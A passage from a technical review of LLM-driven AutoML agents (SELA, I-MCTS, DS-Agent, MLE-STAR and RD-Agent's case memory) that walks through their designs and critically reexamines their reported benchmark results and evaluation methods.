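| B | 1 | 0.60 | 1.4 × √(1.386 / 1) = 1.65 | 2.25 |
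| C | 0 | 0 | 1.4 × √(1.386 / 0.8) = 1.84 | 1.84 |

UCT-DP selects B, and the search moves on to the insights for the next stage below it. Standard UCT would have had to select C. The choice depends on $\alpha_{unvisited}$. At 0.5, C's bonus rises to 1.4 × √(1.386 / 0.5) = 2.33, and UCT-DP selects C, as it does for any value below about 0.54.

In this example, B's bonus exceeds A's by 0.70, so A would need a mean score at least 0.70 higher than B's to be selected. Scores run from 0 to 1, and two reasonable pipelines for the same table usually differ by a few hundredths. For the first ten rollouts, visit counts therefore largely decide where the search goes next, and it spreads its attempts across the tree almost regardless of the results.

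The rest of each rollout follows the usual phases of MCTS. SELA picks one of the selected node's new children at random, and Data Interpreter builds and runs the pipeline. When the search ends, SELA, like AIDE, returns the pipeline with the best validation score.

### The test on 20 tables

Chi and colleagues tested SELA in 2024 on 13 classification and seven regression datasets, taken from Kaggle and the AutoML benchmark of Gijsbers and colleagues. The backbone model was DeepSeek V2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They split each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. SELA had ten rollouts and AIDE ten iterations. Each method ran three times per dataset, except AutoGluon, which ran once because it is deterministic.

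To average across tables, they converted every test result to a normalized score between 0 and 1, here multiplied by 100. For classification this is the F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are correct. For regression, with root-mean-square error $s$, it is

$$NS(s) = \frac{1}{1+\ln(1+s)}$$

| Method | Average normalized score | Average rank of its runs | Tables on which SELA did better |
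|---|---|---|---|
| SELA | 53.3 | 4.8 | |
| AutoGluon | 53.2 | 4.4 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Data Interpreter alone | 47.4 | 8.8 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| AIDE | 47.1 | 7.8 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Auto-sklearn | 46.1 | 7.6 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The ranks run from 1 to 13 because each of the 13 runs on a table is ranked separately. Chi and colleagues lead with win rates of 65% to 80%, which are accurate but make SELA look better than its average scores and ranks do. SELA's average score is level with that of AutoGluon, the strongest rival, and its average rank is worse. Winning 13 of 20 (65%) is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time.

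The regression formula turns large differences in error into small differences in score. A pipeline that misses house prices by $20,000 scores 9.2, and doubling the error to $40,000 lowers the score only to 8.6, while raising an F1 score from 0.50 to 0.60 adds ten points. The regression score also depends on the unit, so the same $20,000 error scores 24.7 if the table lists prices in thousands. The averages therefore mostly reflect the classification tables and the few regression tables with small numbers in the target column.

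Much of Auto-sklearn's low score comes from one failure. *I-MCTS* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which extends SELA, reports results for each table, and on a table about colleges Auto-sklearn scores 2.1 while every other method scores at least 86. This lowers its average over 20 tables by about four points. Chi and colleagues had also capped Auto-sklearn at 600 seconds per table, which is short for a tool whose developers ran 24-hour searches to build its store of configurations. Even so, its best run beat every other method's on five of the 13 classification tables in Liang and colleagues' comparison. AIDE was also at a disadvantage, because its default of five drafts leaves only five of ten iterations for repairs and improvements.

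The tables were also small. Half have fewer than 3,000 rows, and the smallest, on Boston house prices, has 506, which leaves about 100 rows (a fifth) for validation and 100 for the test. Choosing the best of ten pipelines on 100 rows risks the generalization gap, and a test set of the same size gives only a rough measure of the winner's performance. This evaluation doesn't show how SELA would do on images, text or a table with millions of rows.

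### The tree or the pool?

SELA extends Data Interpreter with a pool of insights and a tree search over that pool. To separate their effects, Chi and colleagues ran a version that draws insights from the pool at random and ignores earlier scores. They ran this test on six of the 20 tables, the first two of each task type in alphabetical order.

| Version | Average normalized score on six tables |
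|---|---|
| Data Interpreter alone | 56.4 |
| Random choice of insights, 10 rollouts | 58.6 |
| MCTS over insights, 10 rollouts | 60.9 |

The pool appears to add 2.2 points and the tree 2.3, but the pool probably accounts for only part of the first gain. Data Interpreter's score of 56.4 equals its average on the same six tables in the main test, where it appears to have built one pipeline per run. If so, the random version also gained from making ten attempts and keeping the best, which would help even if the insights were useless.

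The second difference is a fairer test of the tree, since both versions have the same pool and the same number of rollouts. But the gain averages only 2.3 points over six tables, and single runs of LLM agents vary a great deal. On one of the six, a table about clicks on advertisements, AIDE's three runs averaged 26.1 and the best scored 39.4, so the other two averaged about 19. With three runs per table, one run that scores 20 points higher by luck raises the six-table average by 1.1 points. Two such runs among the 18 would produce nearly all of the gain from the tree.

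The UCT-DP formula also gives little reason to expect a large advantage. If visit counts decide most of the first ten choices, the tree search differs from random choice mainly in spreading its attempts more evenly. MCTS might do better with hundreds of rollouts, when the bonuses have shrunk and the averages are more reliable, but Chi and colleagues did not test it on that scale.

### Later tests and reuse

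Liang and colleagues mainly set out to improve SELA's pool of insights. In their system, I-MCTS, the backbone model writes each new insight during the search, after reading the code and results of the parent node and its siblings. On a table about cars sold at auction, they found that SELA's insights were much alike and not specific to the task, while I-MCTS suggested subtracting the year of manufacture from the purchase date to get the car's age at purchase. I-MCTS also has an LLM grade a pipeline before running it. The weight of that grade falls from 1 before the first run to about 0.17 after it, so real scores soon count for more.

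In the I-MCTS paper's ablation on the same six tables, the full system scored 66.8 after ten rollouts, 61.1 without the new way of writing insights, and 66.2 without the LLM's grades to guide the search. The new insights therefore raised the score far more than the grades did, although the grades helped more with five rollouts than with ten (at five, 64.7 with them and 61.9 without).

Their comparison with other systems is much less reliable. Liang and colleagues report an average of 58.6 for I-MCTS on all 20 tables, 55.4 for SELA and 53.2 for AutoGluon. The regression scores for I-MCTS and SELA seem to use base-10 logarithms, while those for AutoGluon use natural logarithms, which give lower scores for the same error. SELA's house-price score of 17.9 corresponds to an error of about $38,600 in base 10, but with natural logarithms it would mean an error of $98, which is not credible. Putting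 every row on the natural scale lowers SELA to about 50.5 and I-MCTS to about 53, which is level with AutoGluon and the original SELA. The ablation table also repeats Chi and colleagues' three scores exactly, although Liang and colleagues name a different backbone model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it does not replicate the original result.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoDP*, tested SELA with even fewer rounds. They adapted it to choose the steps that clean and improve medical question-and-answer data before an LLM trains on it. There were 65 possible plans, but they allowed at most five rounds because each trial meant training a model. They found SELA "only marginally better than random search", which tried five random plans. On one dataset, SELA's results match those of applying every step, which suggests that it had settled on that plan. The test favoured their own system, which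 stops on its own after three to five rounds, whereas five rounds is too few for any version of MCTS to learn much. Still, many real projects can run no more than five rounds when each trial takes a lot of computation.

In SELA, an LLM proposes options and an ordinary algorithm searches them. This approach has worked better with a larger budget and no tree. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote alternative code for up to five modules of an existing tabular model, including preprocessing, architecture and training. The agent tested each alternative on synthetic data and never saw the target datasets. The resulting options were working code, whereas SELA's are sentences that Data Interpreter still has to implement. A standard Bayesian optimiser then searched the modules and the usual hyperparameters together,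 with up to 200 trials per dataset.

On 45 datasets, the enlarged menus improved results by 0.6% on average, and by 2.0% on small and medium regression tables. Performance rose steadily as Sergazinov and colleagues added options to the pool, and the winning combinations differed on all 18 datasets they examined. Both findings favour a broad pool. However, for RealMLP, a neural network whose developers had already tuned its defaults across many datasets, the extra options left regression results unchanged and made classification slightly worse on medium and large tables. Generating the options had a one-time cost of about $10 per model, and the team could reuse them on every dataset. SELA needs a new pool for each task, though its LLM calls cost only about $0.05 per table by Liang and colleagues' count.

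AutoGluon has remained hard to beat on tabular data. In *AgentGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) class SELA among the systems that work inside a fixed scaffold. They did not run SELA, but they ran AIDE with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, on the 16 tabular Kaggle competitions from Weco's own tests. On average, AIDE beat 57.6% of human entrants and AutoGluon, on its "best quality" setting, beat 57.9%. A single agent that used the same model as AIDE and chose its own steps in one long session beat 61.2%.

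## DS-Agent: case-based reasoning from Kaggle solutions

DS-Agent takes its ideas from people who have done well on Kaggle, whereas SELA gets them from its backbone model. Guo and colleagues, of Jilin University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London, presented DS-Agent in July 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes a later system with a case memory that uses DS-Agent as its blueprint.

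Agents at the time often failed to finish data-science tasks even with GPT-4, and Guo and colleagues blame unreasonable plans and invented details. Training the LLM further (fine-tuning) was one possible remedy, but each training example would have required a complete pipeline run, while adding a document to a case bank takes almost no computation.

DS-Agent works in two stages, each with its own case bank. In the development stage, it experiments on a task for five rounds, guided by a bank of human-written advice from Kaggle, and saves the programs that do well in a second bank. In the deployment stage, it retrieves one of these programs for a new task and adapts it in a single pass, with no chance to run the result and fix it.

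### The bank of Kaggle advice

The advice comes from 12 recently finished Kaggle competitions, four each on text, time series and tabular data. For each competition, Guo and colleagues collected the reports of the top ten teams on the private leaderboard and the ten notebooks (documents that mix code with notes) with the best public scores, so the bank can hold at most about 240 texts. Kaggle shows the public leaderboard while a competition runs and settles the final ranks on the private one, which uses different test rows. A high public score is weaker evidence of a good solution than a high private rank, because competitors can keep submitting until something happens to fit the public rows.

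The reports needed only light cleaning. In one, the third-placed entrant in a competition on scoring students' summaries credits most of the success to the pretrained language model DeBERTa and to averaging its weights during training, and lists what did not work, including hand-made features. GPT-3.5 turned the notebooks' code into prose by answering six questions about the design, model architecture, hyperparameters, training objective, advanced techniques and other tricks. The bank therefore initially contains advice but no code.

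### Five rounds of experiments

The agent starts with a description of the task, the data, and a short program that loads the data and guesses at random. It then goes through these steps:

1. Retrieve. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector of numbers, processes the task description $\tau$ and every case $c$ in the bank. DS-Agent takes the five cases with the highest cosine similarity, $\text{sim}(\tau,c)=\cos(\mathbf{E}(\tau),\mathbf{E}(c))$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
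2. Re-rank. The backbone model reads the task, the log of the experiments so far and the five cases. It puts the cases in order of their likely value for the next experiment, and the top case goes forward.
3. Plan. The model reads that case, the log and the latest program, and decides on one next experiment.
4. Code and debug. The model edits the program to carry out the plan, and the harness runs it. If the program crashes, the model reflects on the cause and corrects the code, up to five times.
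5. Log. The model adds a summary of the experiment and its result to the log.
6. Retain. If the result on the test set has improved, DS-Agent stores the task description and the program.
7. Return to step 2, until five rounds are complete.

Guo and colleagues write the loop as

$$p(y^t \mid \tau) = \sum_{l^{t-1}} p_E(l^{t-1} \mid \tau) \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_{RR}(c \mid \tau, l^{t-1})\; p_{LLM}(y^t \mid \tau, c, l^{t-1})$$

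where $y^t$ is the plan in round $t$, $l^{t-1}$ is the feedback from the round before, $p_E$ is the distribution of that feedback and $p_{RR}$ is the re-ranker's choice among the top $k$ cases, with $k=5$. In practice the system computes no sums. Each round has one log, one chosen case and one plan.

The inner sum covers only the five cases from step 1, because the loop returns to re-ranking and never repeats retrieval. A bad result can move the fourth case to first place, but it cannot add a new case. If the embedding model has matched the tasks on surface wording alone, all five cases may be poor, and the feedback cannot replace them.

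The planning prompt keeps the steps small, much like AIDE's atomic changes. The model may tune at most two hyperparameters per step and may not change how the data is split. It may add features only if it knows enough about what the existing ones mean. This last rule is cautious and discourages the kind of step where an LLM has most to offer over AutoML, such as computing the age of a house at sale.

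DS-Agent does not use tree search. In each round, it edits the program from the previous round, even if an earlier program scored better, whereas AIDE would return to the best one.

### Sorting ChatGPT prompts

One of the development tasks was to sort short texts, prompts for ChatGPT, into eight categories. There were 585 labelled examples, of which the agent's scripts kept 117 for validation, and another 585 for testing. The published scripts and their output give the following history:

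| Round | Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression on word counts | 75.2% | 91.5% |
| 2 | BERT, a pretrained language model | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| 4 | RoBERTa with a learning rate ten times higher and more training | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| 5 | The large version of DeBERTa | 94.9% | 98.5% |

After round 3, a greedy policy would have gone back to BERT. DS-Agent stayed with RoBERTa, raised the learning rate, and gained almost 43 points. A chain can get past a bad first version, but it can just as easily move away from a good one.

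In round 2, BERT beat logistic regression by one validation example out of 117, but it was 16 points worse on the test set. Logistic regression's scores on the two sets, 75.2% and 91.5%, are too far apart to be chance, so the validation and test examples probably differ. An agent that chose models by validation score would have replaced a good model with a much worse one.

Guo and colleagues describe this history in the text as a series of validation accuracies ending at 98.46%, but that figure is the test accuracy, and the validation accuracy was 94.87%. The published log for round 4 also repeats the log from round 1 word for word. If the model really received that log, it planned round 5 without being told that round 4 had reached 90.6%.

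### Adapting a saved program

The two stages use different tasks, so no task goes through both, but the saved programs do. In deployment, DS-Agent compares the new task description with the descriptions in its own case bank $\mathcal{B}$ and takes the closest pair of description $\tau_0$ and program $s_0$. The backbone model then writes the new program $s$ in one attempt:

$$p(s \mid \tau) = p_{LLM}\Big(s \;\Big|\; \arg\max_{(\tau_0, s_0) \in \mathcal{B}} \text{sim}(\tau, \tau_0),\; \tau\Big)$$

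The formula no longer includes the feedback $l$, the re-ranking or the debugging. This leaves plain retrieval-augmented generation, though from a bank that the agent filled by running experiments.

In the published example, the new task is to forecast electricity data with 321 variables, and the closest saved task is ett-m2, a forecasting problem with seven variables. The saved program trains two recurrent networks and averages their forecasts, giving more weight to the network with the lower validation loss. The adapted program changes the number of variables from 7 to 321, doubles the width of the network's layers, and drops the second network. It keeps the same loss function, optimiser, batch size and ten training epochs.

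Weaknesses carry over as well. The saved program divides the learning rate by ten at least once per pass. By the fourth pass, the rate is at most a thousandth of its initial value, so the remaining passes can hardly change the network. The electricity program copies this schedule unchanged. With a second round, the agent might have noticed that the loss had stopped falling.

### Results on the 12 development tasks

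Guo and colleagues compared DS-Agent with ResearchAgent, which appears as MLAB in OpenAI's MLE-bench runs. They ran each agent five times on each of the 12 tasks, which covered regression and classification on text and tabular data, as well as forecasting and classification on time series.

DS-Agent with GPT-4 succeeded in every run, where success means building a bug-free model within the allowed steps, regardless of how well it predicts. The paper lists 15 failures with GPT-3.5, of which eight occurred in debugging, five came from unreasonable plans and two from plans too complicated to implement. Still, DS-Agent with GPT-3.5 had a higher success rate than ResearchAgent with GPT-4 on all six kinds of task. A development run cost $1.60 in LLM fees with GPT-4 and $0.06 with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 cost was close to AIDE's cost per competition in the same year.

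The paper mostly reports model quality as ranks. According to the project's code page, Guo and colleagues rank all the models the agents built for a task by test score. An agent's mean rank is the average position of its five models, and its best rank is the position of the best one. Over the 12 tasks, DS-Agent with GPT-4 had a mean rank of 5.0 and a best rank of 1.5, compared with 9.8 and 5.4 for ResearchAgent, also with GPT-4.

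An ablation removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version, with GPT-4 | Average best rank on 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Full DS-Agent | 2.08 |
| Without re-ranking: always uses the most similar case | 2.58 |
| Without case-based reasoning: no Kaggle advice | 3.41 |

The three versions rank in the order the design predicts, but the differences are small. If the versions were equally good, and the ranking for each task covered the 15 models they built between them, each version's best rank would average 16/6, or about 2.67, with a standard error of about 0.5 over 12 tasks. All three results lie within 1.5 standard errors of 2.67. The ablation is therefore only weak evidence that Kaggle advice helps, and almost none that re-ranking does. Most of DS-Agent's lead over ResearchAgent could come from other parts of the harness, such as the debugging step and the one-experiment-at-a-time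 plans.

### Results on the 18 deployment tasks

In deployment, Guo and colleagues gave each system one attempt per run and ran it ten times on each of 18 tasks. One baseline wrote the program with no example (zero-shot), and the other received a random program from the case bank (one-shot). The table's success rates without retrieval come from the better baseline for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and from the zero-shot baseline for Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights.

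| Backbone model | Success without retrieval | Success with DS-Agent | Mean rank, no example | Mean rank, random example | Mean rank, DS-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 99% | 28.2 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 85% | 30.8 | 35.0 | 17.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6% | 31% | 45.3 | 39.4 | 35.5 |

GPT-3.5 with a retrieved program did better than GPT-4 without one. A deployment run cost $0.135 with GPT-4 and $0.0045 with GPT-3.5, more than 90% less than a development run. These costs exclude filling the bank, which costs about $19 for one GPT-4 run on each development task, at $1.60 per run.

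Most of the remaining failures were small coding errors. Of Mixtral's 124 failed runs, 43 used a package without importing it, 36 connected layers of mismatched sizes, and 27 produced an incomplete program. Guo and colleagues note that a debugging step could fix such errors. A working template helps most when the model has a single attempt and cannot run its code. Agents that run their own code can fix a missing import in seconds.

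The ranks for each task fit the explanation that retrieval helped mainly by getting difficult kinds of program to run at all. On the 12 text and time-series tasks, GPT-4's average rank improved from 33.5 with no example to 12.3 with DS-Agent. On five of those tasks, GPT-4 without an example seems to have failed in all ten runs. On the six tabular tasks, where a few calls to a standard library are often enough, its average rank improved only from 17.6 to 13.6. GPT-4 with and without DS-Agent tied for first place in every run on crab ages, and on concrete strength the retrieved program worsened the rank from 15.3 to 32.6.

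### One example, and code in place of advice

Guo and colleagues varied the number of retrieved programs in the GPT-3.5 version of DS-Agent. Performance was worst with none, best with one, and fell quickly as they added more. They explain that the model is prompted to adapt one program, so extra ones only interfere.

Another reason may be that the bank held too few relevant examples. The 12 development tasks cover six kinds of problem, such as forecasting or tabular classification, with two tasks of each kind. If the bank held one program per task, a third example would have to come from a different kind of problem. Irrelevant examples did hurt GPT-3.5, whose average rank was worse with a random program than with none (35.0 against 30.8). The test therefore can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their relevance, and it covers only one model, now old. *Memento* (2025),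 a case-based agent for online research, also worked best with a small, curated memory.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the retrieved program with the Kaggle advice most relevant to the task, and the results were clearly worse on nearly all tasks. They conclude that the model learns more from a solved example of the same form, a task with its program, than from a description of what winners did.

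A saved program is useful here partly because it shows the model details that have little to do with machine learning. All the tasks come with a similar starter program, and each saved case pairs one of these with its completed version, so the model can see where the data comes in, which function to fill in and how to submit predictions. Advice to use DeBERTa and average its weights gives the model a better idea, but the model then has to write unfamiliar code correctly the first time. In the development stage, which uses advice, the model has five rounds and a debugger, so it can try the idea and repair the code. Guo and colleagues did not test saved programs against advice in that stage.

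### Selection on the test set

Step 6 of the development loop uses the test set before the final evaluation. According to both the main text and the pseudocode, DS-Agent makes predictions on the test set after each round and stores the program if the test score has improved. Under this rule, DS-Agent would have rejected BERT in round 2 of the ChatGPT-prompt example, but it would have stored BERT if the rule had used validation scores.

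If the development results use the stored programs, each run's score is the best of five on the test set, which is oracle selection. Among five equally good models with independent errors, the best score is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the models' true quality. For an accuracy near 90% on 585 test examples, that is about 1.4 percentage points, and less if the errors are correlated. The comparison with ResearchAgent is fair only if the same rule applied to both agents. Best rank, the only metric the ablation reports, adds a second selection on the test set because it takes the best of five whole runs by test score.

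Two of the 12 development tasks, handwriting (150 training examples) and ethanol concentration (261), have no validation set. Unless a script holds out some of these few examples for validation, the test score is the only measure of progress.

Test results may also have influenced the plans. Each script prints its test accuracy next to its validation accuracy, and the prompt for the log includes the script's output. In the published example, the model reported only the validation accuracy in the log, but the prompt has no instruction against including the test accuracy.

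The test sets of the 18 deployment tasks had no influence on which programs entered the bank, so the deployment success rates of 99% and 85% do not have this problem. But the bank is a little better than a real user's would be, because the user would have to choose the programs by validation score.

Guo and colleagues discuss whether a bank full of LLM-written programs could reinforce the model's habits. They reply that only high-scoring programs get in, that the revision loop finds new combinations, and that people will go on publishing better solutions. The first reply depends on how reliable the score is. The paper is also inconsistent about storage, since the text adds a successful program to both the bank of Kaggle solutions and the agent's own bank, while the pseudocode adds it only to the agent's own. Under the second rule, DS-Agent carries nothing over from one development task to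 the next and uses its experience only in deployment.

### Ranks and actual scores

Ranks allow an error in prices to be averaged with an accuracy, but they hide the size of the differences. They also depend on how many runs fail. On the electricity task, the three Mixtral systems all have an average rank of exactly 30.0, as they would if all 30 of their runs had failed and tied for the place below 29 working models. On the software defects task, the worst average rank is 72.0. Tasks that most agents can finish therefore carry the most weight in the overall average, because a complete failure on them gets a much worse rank.

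The paper reports actual scores for four tabular development tasks alongside AutoGluon's. The fourth task uses AUROC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Task and metric | AutoGluon | DS-Agent with GPT-4, average of five runs | DS-Agent with GPT-4, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media campaign cost (error, lower is better) | 0.2707 | 0.2947 | 0.2858 |
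| Blueberry yield (error, lower is better) | 305 | 267 | 182 |
| Spaceship Titanic (accuracy) | 0.8044 | 0.7977 | 0.8062 |
| Enzyme substrate (AUROC) | 0.8683 | 0.8322 | 0.9761 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that DS-Agent beats AutoGluon by a large margin on two tasks and matches it on the other two, but this is true only of the best of five runs, picked by test score. On average, AutoGluon did better on three of the four tasks.

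### Familiar tasks and existing code

Guo and colleagues say that the deployment tasks come from the same distribution as the development tasks. The 18 deployment tasks include three of each of the six kinds of problem, and the case bank holds two development tasks of each kind. The published descriptions also follow a template that names the kind of problem in the first line, so an embedding model can find a suitable case fairly easily. The random-example baseline picks an example of the right kind only about one time in six. A baseline that used a random program of the right kind would have shown how much the similarity search itself adds.

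Chi and colleagues, who developed SELA, object that DS-Agent has trouble generating solutions from scratch because it relies on existing codebases. In the deployment stage, it does so by design. The objection applies less to the development stage, where the bank holds advice, but the agent still needs a starter program there. The instructions for adding a new task require someone to write that program, with data loading, training and evaluation, as well as a script for the metric. For a kind of data not yet in the bank, such as images, someone must also collect new cases by hand. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) call this manual work the method's main drawback, and their own system searches the web for models instead.

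An outside test shows how much the starter program matters. In DS-Agent's original tests, that program had already loaded the data. *MLZero* instead gave DS-Agent 25 raw datasets, with three runs on each and three hours per run. DS-Agent produced valid results in 13.3% of runs, and in 20.0% when it wrote code without a retrieved case. *MLZero* attributes DS-Agent's failures on 24% of the datasets to misreading the data and on another 20% to errors in preparing it. Some of the datasets contained images, which DS-Agent's bank does not cover, and the paper was promoting a rival system, although it gave DS-Agent some of that system's output to help it.

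## MLE-STAR and RD-Agent: later ways of retrieving earlier solutions

Later systems are designed to avoid the manual work of filling a case bank like DS-Agent's. MLE-STAR, which Nam and colleagues built at Google Cloud and KAIST in 2025, searches the web for suitable models. A 2026 extension of Microsoft's RD-Agent keeps a case bank, but the agent fills it with its own programs and can carry it from one run to the next.

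### MLE-STAR: a first solution from the web

Nam and colleagues noticed that backbone models favour methods they have seen often. For a Kaggle competition on detecting toxic comments, an LLM might propose logistic regression, and AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a network from 2015, for image classification. MLE-STAR therefore starts with a Google search and builds its first pipeline in four steps:

1. Retrieve. The prompt contains the competition's description and asks for four recent, effective models, each with a short piece of example code. The backbone model may not know how to call an unfamiliar model, so it needs the code as well as the name.
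2. Try each model. The backbone model writes one simple script per retrieved model, with no tuning, and the harness scores it on validation data. If there are more than 30,000 training rows, the script uses a sample of 30,000.
3. Merge. MLE-STAR starts from the best script, adds the next best and averages their predictions. It keeps adding models until the validation score falls.
4. Check the data. Another LLM call compares the merged script with the task description and brings in any data the script has ignored.

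The last step helped in NOMAD 2018, a competition on predicting the properties of materials. Gemini 2.0 Flash had loaded the main table but not the files that describe each crystal's geometry. Adding them cut the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

MLE-STAR retrieves, reuses and revises, but it retains nothing between competitions, so it starts each one with a new search.

### Refining one block at a time

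MLE-STAR then works on one block of code at a time, such as the feature engineering. Nam and colleagues argue that agents that revise the whole program at each step tend to move on to another part before properly exploring the current one.

To choose the block, the backbone model writes an ablation script, which disables or changes two or three parts of the pipeline and prints the score for each version. Another LLM call reads a summary of the results, picks the block with the largest effect, preferably one that MLE-STAR has not yet refined, and suggests a first plan for it. MLE-STAR then tries four plans for that block, and the model sees the scores of the earlier plans before it proposes the next. If $s_t$ is the current script, $c_t$ the chosen block and $c_t^k$ the version of that block under plan $k$, the winning plan is

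$$k^* = \arg\max_{k} h\big(s_t \text{ with } c_t \text{ replaced by } c_t^k\big)$$

The new script replaces the old one only if its validation score is better. MLE-STAR runs this cycle four times, so it tests 16 versions of the pipeline as well as the ablations.

MLE-STAR's published ablation example comes from Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition on predicting which passengers were transported to another dimension. The full pipeline, with boosted trees, had a validation accuracy of 81.96%. Accuracy fell to 78.86% without one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column, and to 81.02% without rescaling the numbers. The scores imply a validation set of about 1,391 rows, so the drops amount to 43 and 13 more wrong predictions. The smaller drop is probably noise, because boosted trees split on the order of the values, which rescaling does not change. The larger drop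 is real but mislabelled. The number of features in the training log falls from 26 to 7, so the ablation script seems to have removed the categories altogether instead of only changing their encoding. MLE-STAR would still have been right to work on those columns, but its choice depends on an LLM writing a valid experiment and interpreting the result correctly.

MLE-STAR produces two solutions in parallel this way. It then spends five rounds trying ways to combine them, such as averaging their predictions or training a small model to weight them. Finally, it removes the 30,000-row limit and trains on all the data.

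### The data-leakage checker

Data leakage is when information from the validation or test rows, or from the answer itself, reaches training. Before each script runs, an LLM call extracts the block that prepares the data and reports whether it leaks. If the block leaks, a second call rewrites it. In one script, the backbone model had filled in missing ages with the median of the training and test rows together, and the second call changed this to the median of the training rows.

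Nam and colleagues also ran MLE-STAR on Spaceship Titanic without the checker, and the model built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Refinement raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. Any search that ranks candidates by validation score would have chosen the worse program. This is only one competition, and they did not measure the medal rate on the whole benchmark without the checker.

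The checker examines how a script handles its data, so it cannot detect whether the idea behind the script came from a web page about the same competition.

### What MLE-STAR achieved

Nam and colleagues ran MLE-STAR on each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite with three random seeds, allowing 24 hours per run on a machine with eight GPUs.

| System | Backbone model | Valid submissions | Medal rate (± one standard error) |
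|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.8% | 25.8% ± 5.4 |
| MLE-STAR, single solution | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 37.9% ± 6.0 |
| MLE-STAR, plain average of two solutions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 43.9% ± 6.2 |
| MLE-STAR, full system | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 43.9% ± 6.2 |
| MLE-STAR, full system | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 63.6% ± 6.0 |

The paper's introduction compares 25.8% with 63.6%, but those results come from different backbone models as well as different harnesses. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both, MLE-STAR won 29 medals and AIDE won 17, a difference of a little over two standard errors. MLE-STAR probably also leads with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since AIDE reached only 36.4% with that model on the same competitions in Chen and colleagues' runs, though the hardware differed. MLE-STAR took 14.1 hours on average and AIDE took 15.4.

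Searching for ways to combine the two solutions won no more medals than plain averaging, but more of the medals were gold (30.3% of runs against 25.8%). The web search's contribution is less clear because Nam and colleagues never ran MLE-STAR without it. The gain over AIDE could come from the retrieved models, the work on single blocks, the checkers or the higher rate of valid submissions.

The MLE-STAR paper also compares its agent with DS-Agent on DS-Agent's four tabular development tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and five seeds for both. MLE-STAR did better on all four, for example scoring 0.910 against 0.873 on the enzyme task. On media campaign cost, however, its error of 0.291 was higher than AutoGluon's. MLE-STAR can also use AutoGluon as a component, and its published plans for combining solutions on Spaceship Titanic average AutoGluon's predictions with LightGBM's.

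### How RD-Agent works

RD-Agent, also written R&D-Agent, divides pipeline building into a research phase for deciding what to try and a development phase for trying it. It has six components, which a developer can replace one by one. In *R&D-Agent*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a medal rate of 35.1% on MLE-bench.

In each round, the backbone model proposes a hypothesis, such as that a certain feature will lower the error, and specifies an experiment to test it. A sub-agent called CoSTEER writes and debugs the code. The harness runs it, an LLM judges the result, and RD-Agent decides whether the new program becomes the current best. CoSTEER also keeps a record of coding errors and their fixes. When a new error appears, it looks for a similar earlier error from any task in the run.

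This memory effectively ends with the run. RD-Agent can save its records to disk, but it cannot search them when it starts a different competition. Felix Stocker of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt set out to add this ability in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*.

### What the memory stores and how it is used

A case in Stocker's system has three parts. The first describes the problem by the type of task and data, the metric and the competition. The second contains the solution's hypothesis, plan summary, model family, main techniques and complete code. The third records the score and how much it improved on the previous best. DS-Agent stored only a task description and a program.

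After RD-Agent writes a hypothesis, the memory layer embeds it together with a description of the task and looks for stored cases with a similarity of at least 0.82. The embedding of a stored case covers its problem and solution fields but not its code, so two programs match because they address similar problems in similar ways, not because their text overlaps. The layer attaches summaries of the matching cases to the hypothesis, with warnings about similar past failures, and gives CoSTEER the full code of each case. The backbone model then reads the old program, writes a new one and debugs it as usual, without a separate procedure for adapting the case.

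In Stocker's pseudocode, the model receives the cases only after it has chosen its hypothesis. The cases can therefore influence the code directly, but they can affect the choice of hypothesis only in later rounds, through the history of the run.

An experiment enters the memory only if its program runs without errors, prints a readable score and improves on the best score so far. Its similarity to the nearest stored case must also be below 0.92, unless it beats that case. A final LLM call labels the techniques but never rejects an experiment. Programs that crash or print no score go into a separate store of failures. The system doesn't store programs that run but bring no improvement, so the agent cannot learn from the memory that an idea was tried and did not help.

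The filter may be looser in practice. One run on NOMAD without retrieval reached its best score in the first round, so under the improvement rule it should have stored only one case, but it stored seven.

Stocker cites older research on deleting cases without losing competence, but its memory can only reject new cases and never removes old ones. This did no harm with 68 cases, though a bank that grows over hundreds of competitions would accumulate outdated programs.

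### Eight rounds on two competitions

Stocker tested the memory on NOMAD and Spaceship Titanic. Each competition had four runs of eight rounds with retrieval switched on and four with it switched off. The system used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model small enough to run on a company's own hardware. In these tests Gemma ran on Google's servers because the workstations had no suitable GPU. RD-Agent requires replies in a strict format that Gemma did not reliably produce, so Stocker wrote software to repair malformed replies and stop the model when it repeated itself endlessly.

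| Average of four runs | NOMAD, no memory | NOMAD, memory | Spaceship Titanic, no memory | Spaceship Titanic, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 0.0608 (error) | 0.0632 (error) | 80.98% (accuracy) | 81.47% (accuracy) |
| Standard deviation of best score | 0.0038 | 0.0027 | 0.42 points | 0.24 points |
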